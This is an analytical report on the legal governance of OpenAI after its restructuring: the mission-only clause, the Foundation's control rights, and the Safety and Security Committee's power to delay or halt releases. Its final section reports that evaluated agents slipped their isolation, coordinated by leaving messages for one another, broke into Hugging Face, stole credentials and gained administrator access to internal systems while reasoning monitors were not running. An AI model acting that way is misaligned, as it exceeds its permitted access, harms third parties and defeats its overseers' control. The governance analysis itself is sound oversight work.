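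When OpenAI Group's directors decide a safety issue, they may not consider the Foundation's financial interest either, because the Foundation is a stockholder. That interest includes a warrant, a right to receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would take average growth of about 16.6% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed when the public might be better off with caution.

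A director could still argue that losing $2 billion would harm the mission itself. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told employees in December 2026 that revenue "helps pay for the research and compute" that make AI capabilities cheaper and more widely available, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. The director could also argue that a three-month delay would let a less careful company take the lead. The clause probably permits both arguments because both are about the mission, but she would have to explain how the money or the lead would make AGI better for humanity. In an ordinary PBC, the stockholders' loss would count without that explanation.

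The clause limits what the directors may consider but leaves the decision to them. It sets no level of risk at which they must hold a model back. A board would comply if it considered only the mission, sincerely concluded that humanity needed the model immediately, and released it.

The clause also addresses the board, but executives and engineers make most of the decisions that affect safety, such as how to isolate an experimental model during a test. The memorandum does not list executives or engineers among the people who must consider only the mission. The board must apply the clause when it supervises them, but it can do so only for decisions it hears about.

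### Why the clause relies on section 141(a)

The California memorandum describes the mission-only clause as "consistent with Section 141(a)" of Delaware's corporation law. The drafters needed legal authority for the clause because it makes directors disregard two of the three sets of interests that section 365 requires them to balance. A board resolution or published policy could not have overridden that statutory duty. A certificate has a better claim to do so because section 141(a) expressly allows it to change how the board manages the company.

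A stockholder could reasonably object that section 365 contains no exception for certificates that say something else, and that under section 361 the special rules for PBCs prevail over the general ones wherever the two differ. But the clause limits the board's power in one area, which section 141(a) allows, and investors bought their shares under a public certificate containing it. The attorneys general of both states evidently thought the clause valid, since they made it a condition of the restructuring, but their opinion would not bind a judge.

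### Which decisions are "safety and security issues"?

The clause has its full effect only if people know when it applies, and Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had never publicly described what it counts as a safety or security issue. Under the California memorandum, the term includes all actions and decisions that members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) take in that role, so the company's board must treat any matter the committee acts on as a safety issue. Wiblin observed that if the committee's members can define the term, there is "almost no limit" to the constraints they could put on releases. But when the committee has not taken up a matter, someone at the company has to decide whether it is a safety issue.

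Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, but has received no public answer. A director who wanted the clause to cover the contract could point out that soldiers may rely on a model in situations where its errors kill people, and that a military customer may want OpenAI to relax safeguards it applies to everyone else. A director who wanted the contract left out could say that OpenAI was selling an existing model to a new customer, and that whether to work with the armed forces is a political or ethical question. Perhaps the most natural reading is that the clause covers the contract's safeguards but not its price. That division would be hard to maintain if the customer offered more money for fewer restrictions.

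It is just as hard to say whether the pace of training is a safety matter. In August 2026 OpenAI restarted its largest training run, which it had held back after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Resuming training after a security failure is clearly a safety decision. But the pace of training also depends on how many chips the company orders and how many researchers it hires, often a year or more in advance, and boards usually treat those as financial decisions. The committee's remit favors a broad reading of safety, since it covers safety practices in "model development and deployment". On a narrow reading, the directors could consider investors' returns when deciding how fast to build a model and would have to disregard them only when deciding whether to release it.

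Whether an issue counts as safety and security determines which reasons the directors may lawfully act on. The ordinary balancing duty applies to all other issues. Not For Private Gain criticizes the clause, for example, for not expressly covering lobbying, where a company's commercial interests and its mission can easily conflict. The unpublished contract on the committee's approval right would probably settle much of what the category covers, because it has to describe the same issues.

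### The Foundation's Class N stock

The Foundation holds all of OpenAI Group's Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it can also replace them at any time. On paper, the Foundation is much stronger than Anthropic's trust, which fills three of seven board seats on its own.

The Foundation must also approve six kinds of action in writing before the company takes them. The California memorandum, which quotes most of them from the certificate, lists them as follows:

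1. amending the company's Corporate Governance Guidelines;
2. amending any part of Article III;
3. agreeing to or completing a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that usually covers a merger or a sale of the company, or selling material assets;
4. issuing more Class N stock;
5. creating or issuing other stock that can vote in the election of directors, with exceptions for some Class B stock;
6. changing the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N stock.

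All six are meant to keep the other provisions in place. For example, because the mission-only clause is in Article III, the company's directors and investors cannot delete it without the Foundation's consent. The training or release of a model is not among the six.

The Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice of changes to the company's mission as stated in the certificate, and of material reductions in the Class N rights. Removing the mission-only clause would arguably be neither, since it would leave the mission and the Class N stock unchanged. The attorney general would still have a strong complaint, because the memorandum separately records that the certificate contains the clause, but he might have to make it after the amendment had taken effect.

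The greater weakness is that the Foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. When Not For Private Gain checked in September 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Directors who wanted to amend Article III would vote for the amendment as the company's board and then decide, as the Foundation's board, whether to approve it. In the second vote, their duty is only to the nonprofit and its mission. The memorandum requires annual training on this difference, and the company's own compliance chief gives part of it.

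Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's control does little for the mission and mainly protects the directors from large stockholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defense against a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. Such a defense gives the company's management a reason to want the Class N rights that has nothing to do with safety, but it does not show that the rights are a sham, because they could serve both purposes.

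### How investors can remove a director

The California memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole power" to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. The wording differs because Article V of the certificate also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the other stockholders can still carry it, but they need 66.7 of the remaining 74 percentage points, or about 90% of the shares the Foundation does not own. They would need Microsoft's votes, since the rest of them together hold only 47%.

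On a board of nine, investors who managed this could remove three directors in a year. The Foundation would choose the replacements and could appoint three people with the same views as those removed. The investors could not remove more until the next year, while the Foundation could replace all nine directors in one meeting.

Even so, the stockholders' power to remove directors puts a director who wants to delay a profitable model in an awkward position. The mission-only clause forbids her to consider the stockholders' financial interests, but it does not limit their reasons for voting, so they can remove her because the delay cost them too much. Not For Private Gain counts this as a weakening of nonprofit control. The weakening is probably small while the Foundation has a quarter of the shares, though a director may dislike the prospect of a removal vote even if she doesn't expect to lose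 it.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, of Harvard, think investors have too little protection. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) call the people who guard OpenAI's mission "fully insulated" because investors cannot take away their power. At Anthropic, by contrast, a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust. The certificate mostly supports this description of OpenAI. Investors can slowly remove individual directors, but they cannot take away the Foundation's right to choose their replacements.

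Fried and Reiter mainly worry that such guardians may do too much and defeat their own mission. In 2021, independent directors at the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's decided not to renew the license of its Israeli distributor. The parent company, Unilever, responded by giving the distributor what it needed to keep selling permanently. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, after which several of its most safety-minded researchers left to start possible competitors. They acknowledge that two cases are few. The mission-only clause also requires something narrower than what either board did, since a board can hold back one model for three months without dismissing anyone. The warning applies more to the Class N power, which works by replacing people.

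### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. The details would depend on agreements in each case, but a typical condition for assisting might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

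This would be a large sacrifice, and OpenAI would have several ways to avoid it under the text. OpenAI would presumably judge for itself whether a rival such as Anthropic was value-aligned, while competing with it for customers. It would also estimate the rival's chance of success. Suppose it gave Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself a 65% chance. Anthropic would meet the two-year test, but OpenAI could say it expected to build AGI first, so the promise did not apply. This is close to OpenAI's actual position, since Altman said in 2026 that he expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

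The California and Delaware attorneys general describe OpenAI's commitment to its Charter differently. California's memorandum has the company "publish" the document, described there as setting out the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. The Delaware attorney general's announcement, on the state's news site Delaware News (2025), lists "the PBC using the principles" among the commitments she secured. Publishing the Charter and then ignoring it would satisfy California's wording but not the Delaware announcement's. However, the announcement is only a summary, and Not For Private Gain treats the corresponding paragraph of the Delaware statement itself as a duty to publish. Still, an attorney in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", which suggests that the office wanted more than publication.

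People who helped win these concessions have described their effect inconsistently. The summary of the 80,000 Hours interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer and one of the people behind Not For Private Gain, states that the promise "remains binding". The group's own statement from the same month concludes that the promise could be legally binding on the company only if it were in the certificate, and it is not there.

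The group's statement is closer to the truth, but "only" is too strong, because a company can bind itself by contract as well as by certificate, and an agreement with an attorney general can also have legal force. But the California memorandum is an agreement with the nonprofit, and its operative verb is "publish". The OpenAI Charter also leaves the details to later agreements, so a judge would have trouble working out what the company had to do.

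The promise could still affect how a court reads the certificate. Lawfare notes that case law in both states lets courts consider outside evidence when deciding whether an organization has followed its articles of incorporation. The OpenAI Charter would be good evidence that the mission does not require OpenAI to build AGI itself. So would Brockman's statement that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. If the board decided to stop competing with a safer rival and investors complained, the directors could rely on the Charter, Brockman's statement and the mission-only clause. The evidence would be much less help to someone trying to force an unwilling board to stop, because directors could sincerely conclude from the same mission that OpenAI should continue.

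OpenAI has published newer principles that do not mention stepping aside for another project. Euronews (2026) reported the omission in April and took it to mean that OpenAI would no longer do so. But the OpenAI Charter, which still contained the promise to step aside, was on the company's website in September. OpenAI has given little indication of which document its directors would follow if a rival came close.

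### What a share offering would change

OpenAI submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026 without deciding when to go public, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. The prospectus was still confidential in early December, and Mint expected the listing in 2027.

Nothing in the California memorandum ends the Class N rights when the company lists its shares. They last as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give it up. The Foundation must approve in writing any new stock in the offering that can vote on directors, and any change to the certificate that harms the Class N holder. A material reduction in the Class N rights would also require the 21 days' notice to California. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights and the SSC's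 contractual powers will survive the listing, and to publish any approvals the Foundation gives. The SSC's powers are less secure than the Class N rights because they rest on a contract that the public cannot read.

An offering would also dilute the Foundation's ordinary shares. If new investors bought 10% of the enlarged company, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 23.4%, and the other shareholders would need about 87% of their votes, down from 90%, to remove a director against its wishes. This change is small, and thousands of scattered investors would be harder to organize than a few large ones, but later share sales could add up to a larger change.

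Commercial pressure on the board would probably change more than the voting arithmetic. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) describes a memo in which Brockman adopted "time-discounted revenue" as the company's guiding measure. This measure values a dollar next year less than a dollar today, so any delay to a profitable model lowers it, even if customers eventually spend the same amount. Brockman also told employees to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission". The mission-only clause already forbids directors to delay or hurry a model for the stockholders' financial benefit, but only if they recognize the decision as a safety issue.

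## What authority do the attorneys general's conditions give OpenAI's safety committee?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop the company from releasing a model for any safety reason its members find convincing. It is not required to do so, and it may be unable to stop OpenAI from training a model or testing one in-house. Its authority comes mainly from paragraphs 9 to 11 of the memorandum that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI's nonprofit, and Delaware's conditions are nearly the same. The mission-only clause limits the reasons for which OpenAI's directors may act, and these paragraphs go further by letting a separate body block what those directors want.

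### From recommendations to a power to halt

When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. One of the four directors leading it was Sam Altman, the chief executive whose launches it would review.

OpenAI reformed the committee that September, after the committee's 90-day review of the company's safety practices. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists four members, not including Altman: Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair, with Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. The committee would now, "along with the full board", oversee model launches and have the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

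"Along with the full board" might mean that either body could delay a launch or that both had to agree. The California memorandum supports the first reading. Paragraph 11 does not mention the board, and it says that the SSC "has and will continue to have" the authority to require mitigations, which implies that the committee already had this power in 2025. If the committee had needed the board's agreement until then, the memorandum gave it new authority to act alone.

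### What the committee oversees and approves

Paragraph 9 makes the SSC a committee of the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, rather than of the company, OpenAI Group. Its members therefore act for an organization whose only duty is to the mission. If the SSC belonged to OpenAI Group, the company's board could presumably change its membership or powers whenever the committee became inconvenient.

The paragraph describes the committee's job by quoting a resolution of the board of the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The committee oversees and reviews "safety and security processes and practices" with respect to "model development and deployment" at the Foundation and its "controlled affiliates", which include OpenAI Group as long as the Foundation controls it. If the Foundation gave up its Class N stock, OpenAI Group could argue that it was no longer a controlled affiliate and that the committee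 no longer had authority over it.

The authority to oversee and review lets the SSC examine and comment, but not refuse. Later in the paragraph, the company and the Foundation promise to sign a contract that adds the power to refuse, by giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.

An approval right is stronger than a power to halt because it blocks a release when the committee fails to act. Suppose the committee has five members and OpenAI plans to release a model on Friday. Two members favor the release, two oppose it, and the fifth is on a long flight. With no majority either way, OpenAI can't release the model if it needs the committee's approval, but it can if the committee only has a power to halt. Part-time directors overseeing a large company will often be late, divided or short of information, so this difference could determine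 whether some models are released.

The word "effective" makes it harder to tell which of these the committee has. It could mean that the approval right has to work in practice, or that the arrangement only amounts to an approval right, for example because the company promises to consult the committee and not to proceed over its objection. Under that kind of promise, the model in the example would probably be released on Friday.

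The approval right must also be "consistent with current practice", meaning the practice before the restructuring. This protects the committee's existing authority but may also limit the committee to it. If the committee used to review only major launches, a contract limited to major launches would be consistent with that practice. Few people outside OpenAI and the attorneys general's offices know what the practice was.

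### The power to require mitigations

Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require "mitigation measures—up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee could require another month of testing, or insist that OpenAI withhold a model's most dangerous abilities from ordinary customers. Because the paragraph mentions AI systems as well as models, it also covers a new product built on an old model. If OpenAI wanted to let an existing model make payments from users' bank accounts, the committee could object even if the model had been on sale for a year.

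The committee can probably also act after a launch. Restricting access to a model is an ordinary mitigation measure, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would receive reports of monitoring after release. However, withdrawing a model from customers is not literally "halting the release", and OpenAI could argue that a complete withdrawal is more drastic than a halted release, the most extreme measure named in the relevant paragraph of the conditions.

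Under the same paragraph, the committee has this authority even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The thresholds are not specified, but they are presumably those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This provision is valuable because executives could otherwise answer the committee's concerns by pointing out that the model had passed every test. Tests miss things, particularly abilities that nobody thought to test for, and the committee can act on concerns that the framework does not cover.

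The paragraph does not address the opposite case, in which a model exceeds a threshold and OpenAI wants to release it anyway. The committee may halt that release too, but the memorandum specifies no score, finding or incident that would require it to. Nor does the memorandum require OpenAI to follow its own thresholds. Suppose the framework said that no model scoring above 70 on a certain test could be released without extra safeguards. The committee could stop a model that scored 40 or allow one that scored 90 to be released without the safeguards.

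The members have a general duty under paragraph 5 to act "in support and furtherance of the Mission" and with loyalty and care. A member who allowed a dangerous model to be released to protect the value of her own shares would breach this duty, but one who made an honest misjudgement probably would not.

### Does it reach models that OpenAI has not released?

A model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an evaluation, and OpenAI had not released the models involved. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November, alleging that OpenAI had developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, in breach of a law against unfair business practices. It therefore matters whether the SSC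 could have ordered OpenAI to stop such an evaluation.

On a narrow reading, the committee can halt only releases. A release is the only act that paragraph 11 names as something the committee can halt, and the phrase "up to and including" suggests that halting one is its strongest power. OpenAI's 2024 description of the committee's authority also concerned "model launches". Paragraph 9 mentions development, but the committee's role there concerns "processes and practices". For example, the committee could approve the company's general rules for isolating models during tests, and the company would then decide when to run each test.

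On a broad reading, "mitigation measures" can apply at any time, and suspending a dangerous test is an obvious way to mitigate its danger. Suspending a test is also usually a smaller intervention than halting a release, which is the top of the scale, because a week's pause in testing costs much less than keeping a finished product off the market. The approval right also covers the company's safety-related actions "as described above", which refers back to model development as well as deployment, and development consists mostly of training and evaluation.

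Internal use is a harder case. OpenAI may use a model to write its own code for months before customers see it. Most people would not call that a release, but it could be a deployment, since Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to models the company deploys internally. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 mostly concerns external deployment, but it is weaker evidence of what the parties meant in 2025, because the company wrote it seven months after the memorandum to comply with California's SB 53 and a European code of practice.

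The broad reading fits the memorandum better, because it would be odd to negotiate an oversight body for "model development" that could not require anything until a launch. But the words that most clearly let the committee stop something apply to releases, so an executive who wanted to continue a training run against its wishes could reasonably argue that it lacked the authority to stop the run.

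Even on the narrow reading, the SSC could block a model's release until OpenAI changed how it tested the model. This would put pressure on OpenAI as long as it wanted to sell the model, but much less if it meant to keep the model for its own research, such as helping to design the model's successors.

### Two documents the public cannot read

The committee's authority comes from two other documents, which the memorandum quotes or describes but does not attach. The first is a unanimous written consent, a resolution that directors pass by all signing it instead of voting at a meeting. The nonprofit's board adopted it on 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the reformed committee. The second is the contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that contains the approval right.

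The written consent was probably enough when the nonprofit managed the business itself, because its board could delegate part of its authority to a committee and the business had to comply. Since October 2025, the business has belonged to a separate corporation with its own board. The Foundation's board can still delegate its own powers to the committee, but those powers no longer include deciding whether to release a model. The company has to agree to let the committee make that decision, and it does so in the contract.

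If that contract turned out to be narrow, the SSC would have difficulty relying on paragraph 11 instead, because the company is not a party to the memorandum. The Foundation could still use its Class N stock to replace the company's directors, but that is a slow and disruptive way to stop one release, and nearly all the people who would have to vote for it are also directors of the company.

OpenAI does not appear to have published either document. Not For Private Gain asked for the written consent in November 2025, describing the committee's powers as "either under-defined or further defined in nonpublic documents". The group noted that by September 2026 OpenAI had not said whether the contractual right remained in place. OpenAI may have attached the contract to its draft prospectus, which is also confidential.

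The secrecy is hard to justify on security grounds. Publishing which decisions need the committee's approval, and how many members make a majority, would not help anyone steal a model. OpenAI might reasonably want to withhold some details, such as how quickly the committee must respond before a launch, because rivals could use them to guess release dates, but it could redact those.

The company and the Foundation must send the attorney general any material amendment to the contract "promptly", so he may see it only after it has taken effect. But paragraph 11 requires the Foundation to notify him in advance of any material change to the committee's authority, which would presumably include a contract amendment that weakened the approval right.

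The memorandum protects a less important contract better. Under paragraph 13, the company must supply the Foundation with staff and other resources through a Support and Services Agreement, and nobody can terminate that agreement without the Foundation's written consent. Paragraph 9 has no such protection for the contract containing the approval right. If the company ended that contract, the attorney general could complain that the memorandum requires one to exist, but a similar consent requirement in paragraph 9 would have settled the point.

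### Who sits on the committee and what they learn

Paragraph 10 requires the SSC's chair to be a director of the Foundation and not of the company. It names Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but does not specify how long he should remain. The other members may sit on both boards. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman still serve on the committee, as they did in 2024, most of its members are also directors of the company it oversees. These directors can approve a launch on the company's board and then review it on the committee.

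The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He also receives the information the board regularly gets, and anything more it receives on safety and security. This gives him about as much information as a director has, which is a strong right if problems reach the board. But if an engineer notices that agents in separate tests are leaving messages for each other, and her manager decides that this is harmless and the board is never told, the chair is not entitled to hear about it. The memorandum does not require the company's staff to report incidents to the committee, nor does it give the committee's other members the chair's access to meetings.

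Within a year of the restructuring, a second Foundation director also had to serve only on the Foundation's board. California's version calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. Read literally, this might have required someone already on the board in October 2025 to leave the company's board. Under the Delaware Department of Justice's summary, the Foundation needs two directors who are not on the company's board, so a new director could meet the requirement.

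In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). He would also become a non-voting observer on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, accepts that his appointment met the condition but points out that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

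The Foundation chose to put Christiano on the SSC, and the attorneys general's conditions did not require it. Both states' texts require only seats on the Foundation's board, although Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* describes the condition as two independent seats on the SSC. The Foundation could have chosen an expert in running charities and given her no role in safety.

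### Staff and resources

Directors who meet a few times a month cannot examine a frontier model by themselves. They need people who can read an evaluation and rerun part of it. Paragraph 13 is the only condition under which they could get such help. It says the company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the services and resources it reasonably requires for its mission, including employees, research and access to models. If the company and the Foundation disagree about what the Foundation reasonably requires, the Foundation's board decides.

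This is one of the stronger conditions in the memorandum. If the Foundation asked for twenty engineers to check the company's safety tests and the company offered five, the Foundation's board could insist on twenty. The company could object that the request was unreasonable, but under the condition the board decides whether it is, provided the board itself acts reasonably.

The paragraph does not mention the SSC, though. It gives the Foundation a right to ask for help, which the Foundation may use for grantmaking, for safety oversight or not at all. *OpenAI Report Card* goes further than the text when it states that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly. Engineers on loan from the company would also be checking the work of colleagues and managers they would later return to. To get independent staff, the Foundation would have to hire its own, which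 it can easily afford.

### What the attorneys general learn, and when

The memorandum has several conditions that keep California informed. They are more precise about corporate transactions than about safety.

| Subject | What California is entitled to |
|---|---|
| The contract on the approval right | A copy, and copies of material amendments, "promptly" |
| A material change to the committee's authority | Advance notice, with no period stated |
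| A change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in Class N rights, or moving either headquarters out of California | At least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents |
| The company's operations and progress | Meetings with senior company staff every quarter, and with the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year |
| Progress toward the mission | A public report at least once a year |
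| A halted release or a safety incident | No specific provision |

The 21-day notice period gives the attorney general time to investigate. Under paragraph 20, a notice must include all the material facts, and an incomplete one does not count as filed. He can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense. None of these terms apply to a change in the SSC's authority, which requires only advance notice. The Foundation could meet that requirement by telling him on Monday evening that its board would vote on Tuesday to limit the committee to major launches. He could still object or go to court, but he would have one night to decide and would have to pay for any experts himself.

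Replacing the committee's members requires no notice, unless that counts as a change to the committee's authority, which would be a strained reading. A board that thought the SSC too cautious would find it simpler to appoint less cautious members than to rewrite the committee's powers. The memorandum's only limit on this is that the chair cannot sit on the company's board.

The meetings could be useful, because the company must provide "timely information about its operations" for them. If an attorney general asked every quarter whether any model had escaped its test environment, the company would find it hard to mislead them for long. But only senior company staff and members of a different Foundation committee must make themselves available. The SSC's members need not attend, though they would know best what worried them and whether the company had listened.

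The annual report must demonstrate OpenAI's "progress toward its mission", but the memorandum does not specify the report's contents. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report only to its stockholders, so a public report is an improvement. But OpenAI can report medical discoveries and omit every model the SSC delayed. A scholar of nonprofit accountability makes the same point about the company's reporting in general, writing in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* that its board decides which benefits and harms to report.

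### An agreement in California and a statement in Delaware

California and Delaware obtained nearly the same promises. Going by the paragraph numbers in Not For Private Gain's two reviews, 19 of the first 21 paragraphs in California's memorandum have a counterpart in the Delaware statement. Of the other two, one keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California and the other concerns the charitable assets the nonprofit holds there.

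The attorneys general's conditions differ more in their legal form. In California's agreement, the attorney general promises not to object to the restructuring, and the nonprofit promises to carry out what the memorandum describes. The agreement names a court for disputes and neither party can end it alone, so it would remain enforceable under a new Foundation board or a new attorney general who cared less about AI.

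California's promise not to object to the restructuring depends on OpenAI having given accurate information and left out nothing material. The memorandum also calls OpenAI's commitments "Representations", a word lawyers normally use for statements of fact, but introduces them with "It is therefore agreed". This gives the attorney general two ways to respond to a broken commitment. He can treat it as a breach of the agreement, or he can argue that he relied on an untrue statement and is free to challenge the restructuring. Such a challenge would be a drastic step years later, when investors have bought and sold shares relying on the new structure.

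Under another clause, the memorandum contains all the terms, and no other understandings count, "oral or otherwise". If OpenAI's lawyers assured the state's negotiators that "release" would include internal use, for example, California could not enforce that assurance as a separate promise. A court might still consider the assurance when interpreting an ambiguous word, but writing it into the memorandum would have been much safer.

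A statement of no objection, by contrast, is formally a regulator's announcement that it will not challenge a transaction. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, attached conditions to hers, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes them as "commitments from the company". A judge might well treat those commitments as binding, since OpenAI made them to obtain something it needed. But a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that Jennings had only explained why she chose not to object. That argument would be hard to make about a document that OpenAI had signed as a party.

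The Delaware Governor's Office called the outcome a "settlement" in the title of *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) and an "agreement" in the text. A settlement normally binds both sides. The governor's wording would carry little weight in court, but it suggests that people in the state government thought they had obtained more than an explanation.

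Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, so she can act if its directors neglect their duties, whatever legal force her 2025 statement has. The conditions help her mainly by making a breach easier to identify. It is much simpler to show that a second independent director is missing than that a board has been careless about safety.

California's agreement also has a weakness because the company, OpenAI Group, did not sign it. A deputy general counsel of another OpenAI entity, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, signed for the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. The company could hardly have signed as a public benefit corporation, since it became one only the next day, but the agreement does not require it to join later.

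Many of the promises are nevertheless about the company. For example, the memorandum states that the company "will" publish annual reports and sign the contract on the approval right. Since a contract normally binds only those who make it, these are best understood as the nonprofit's promises to make the company act, which it can do because it appoints the company's directors. If the company ignored the SSC, the attorney general's clearest claim would therefore be against the nonprofit, for failing to make the company comply.

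### What the states secured and what the nonprofit lost

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said that a year and a half of investigation and negotiation had secured concessions. Under them, he said, "safety will be prioritized", charitable assets would be used for their intended purpose, and OpenAI would stay in California.

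Jennings spent about a year on her review and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. She wanted the mission to outrank the company's financial interests, and she wanted the nonprofit to keep control and be treated fairly in money and access to technology. Her office calls the SSC "a critical decision maker" for the whole OpenAI enterprise. She told Delaware Public Media that the measures "sufficiently make safety and security the first interest of these organizations" and that she would sue if she had to.

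In the same interview, Jennings said she expected the safety expert among the independent directors to report any issues immediately. Kolter or Christiano may well do so, but neither the California memorandum nor her office's summary of the Delaware conditions requires a director to report a safety problem to an attorney general. A director who reported one without the board's permission might have to consider whether he was breaking a duty of confidentiality.

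The critics' group Not For Private Gain considers the SSC's approval right the most important improvement on OpenAI's December 2024 proposal, but calls the result "a significant downgrade" from the structure that existed before the proposal. Under that structure, the nonprofit managed the whole business and could have refused a deal with a particular investor, or slowed the company's growth because the AI race itself seemed dangerous. It now keeps a veto over safety and security decisions, but otherwise can do little more than choose the company's directors.

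The attorneys general also lost some authority, because they can supervise the company only as far as the nonprofit controls it. Not For Private Gain suggests that they may still supervise OpenAI more closely in practice than before, because they now have specific promises to check and regular meetings where they can ask about them. This seems right, since meeting OpenAI's executives every quarter under a narrower power protects the public more than holding a broader power that officials seldom use.

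The group also argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Those reasons would be hard to prove, because committee members who wanted to protect OpenAI's revenue would be unlikely to say so and could describe almost any release as good for humanity. Not For Private Gain therefore wants the attorneys general to require the committee to record its reasons at the time of each important decision. The memorandum does not require such records. Without them, an attorney general who suspected the committee's motives might have little evidence except what its members remembered and were willing to say months later.

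## How has OpenAI's safety committee used its authority since 2025?

By May 2026, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had twice formally asked the company to delay a model. That summer and autumn, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI paused training twice, released a model with critical cyber capabilities and shelved that model's planned successor. Management appears to have made most of these decisions. The committee's best-documented role was overseeing the investigation into the break-in.

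### What Kolter told the court

Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk claimed that Sam Altman and others had betrayed the nonprofit's mission in pursuit of profit (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain's September review of OpenAI's compliance (2026), Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that the request had itself delayed the model. He also said that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

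Kolter's testimony is good evidence, since he was under oath and knows what the committee did, although any chair would like his committee to look effective. The informal delays may be more revealing than the formal ones, because a request for data delays a launch only if the launch has to wait for the committee's answer. OpenAI therefore seems, in practice, to wait for the committee to finish its review, as it would have to if the committee had a real approval right.

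The quoted testimony does not identify the models, the dates or the committee's concerns. The committee has had the authority to delay releases since September 2024, so one or both formal requests may predate the restructuring. It is also unclear how much OpenAI gave up by delaying. The lack of pushback would be impressive if the committee held back a flagship model for three months while a rival launched, but less so if it only wanted five more days to finish a test, since OpenAI would have given up very little.

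Executives may have accepted the delays because they respect the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays that executives were willing to accept. Only a serious disagreement would show which explanation is right. Kolter spoke of delays the committee "requested", although the California memorandum lets it require them. If nobody resisted, the committee never had to test that power against a refusal.

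### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, during a test of the agents' cyber abilities. According to Not For Private Gain's review, OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate and around 700 joined the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI took about a week to realize its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

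OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to intervene. In May, a team noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages but did not understand their significance. On 27 June, the company's incident responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. It has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to check models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

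Staff made these decisions, and it is not public whether anyone told the committee about the messages, the responders' finding or the crash. A warning that stopped with the responders would not have reached Kolter through the company's board. The committee's members made a serious mistake if they knew about the crash and let testing resume. If they didn't know, the company's process for reporting problems was at fault, and more cautious members would not have helped.

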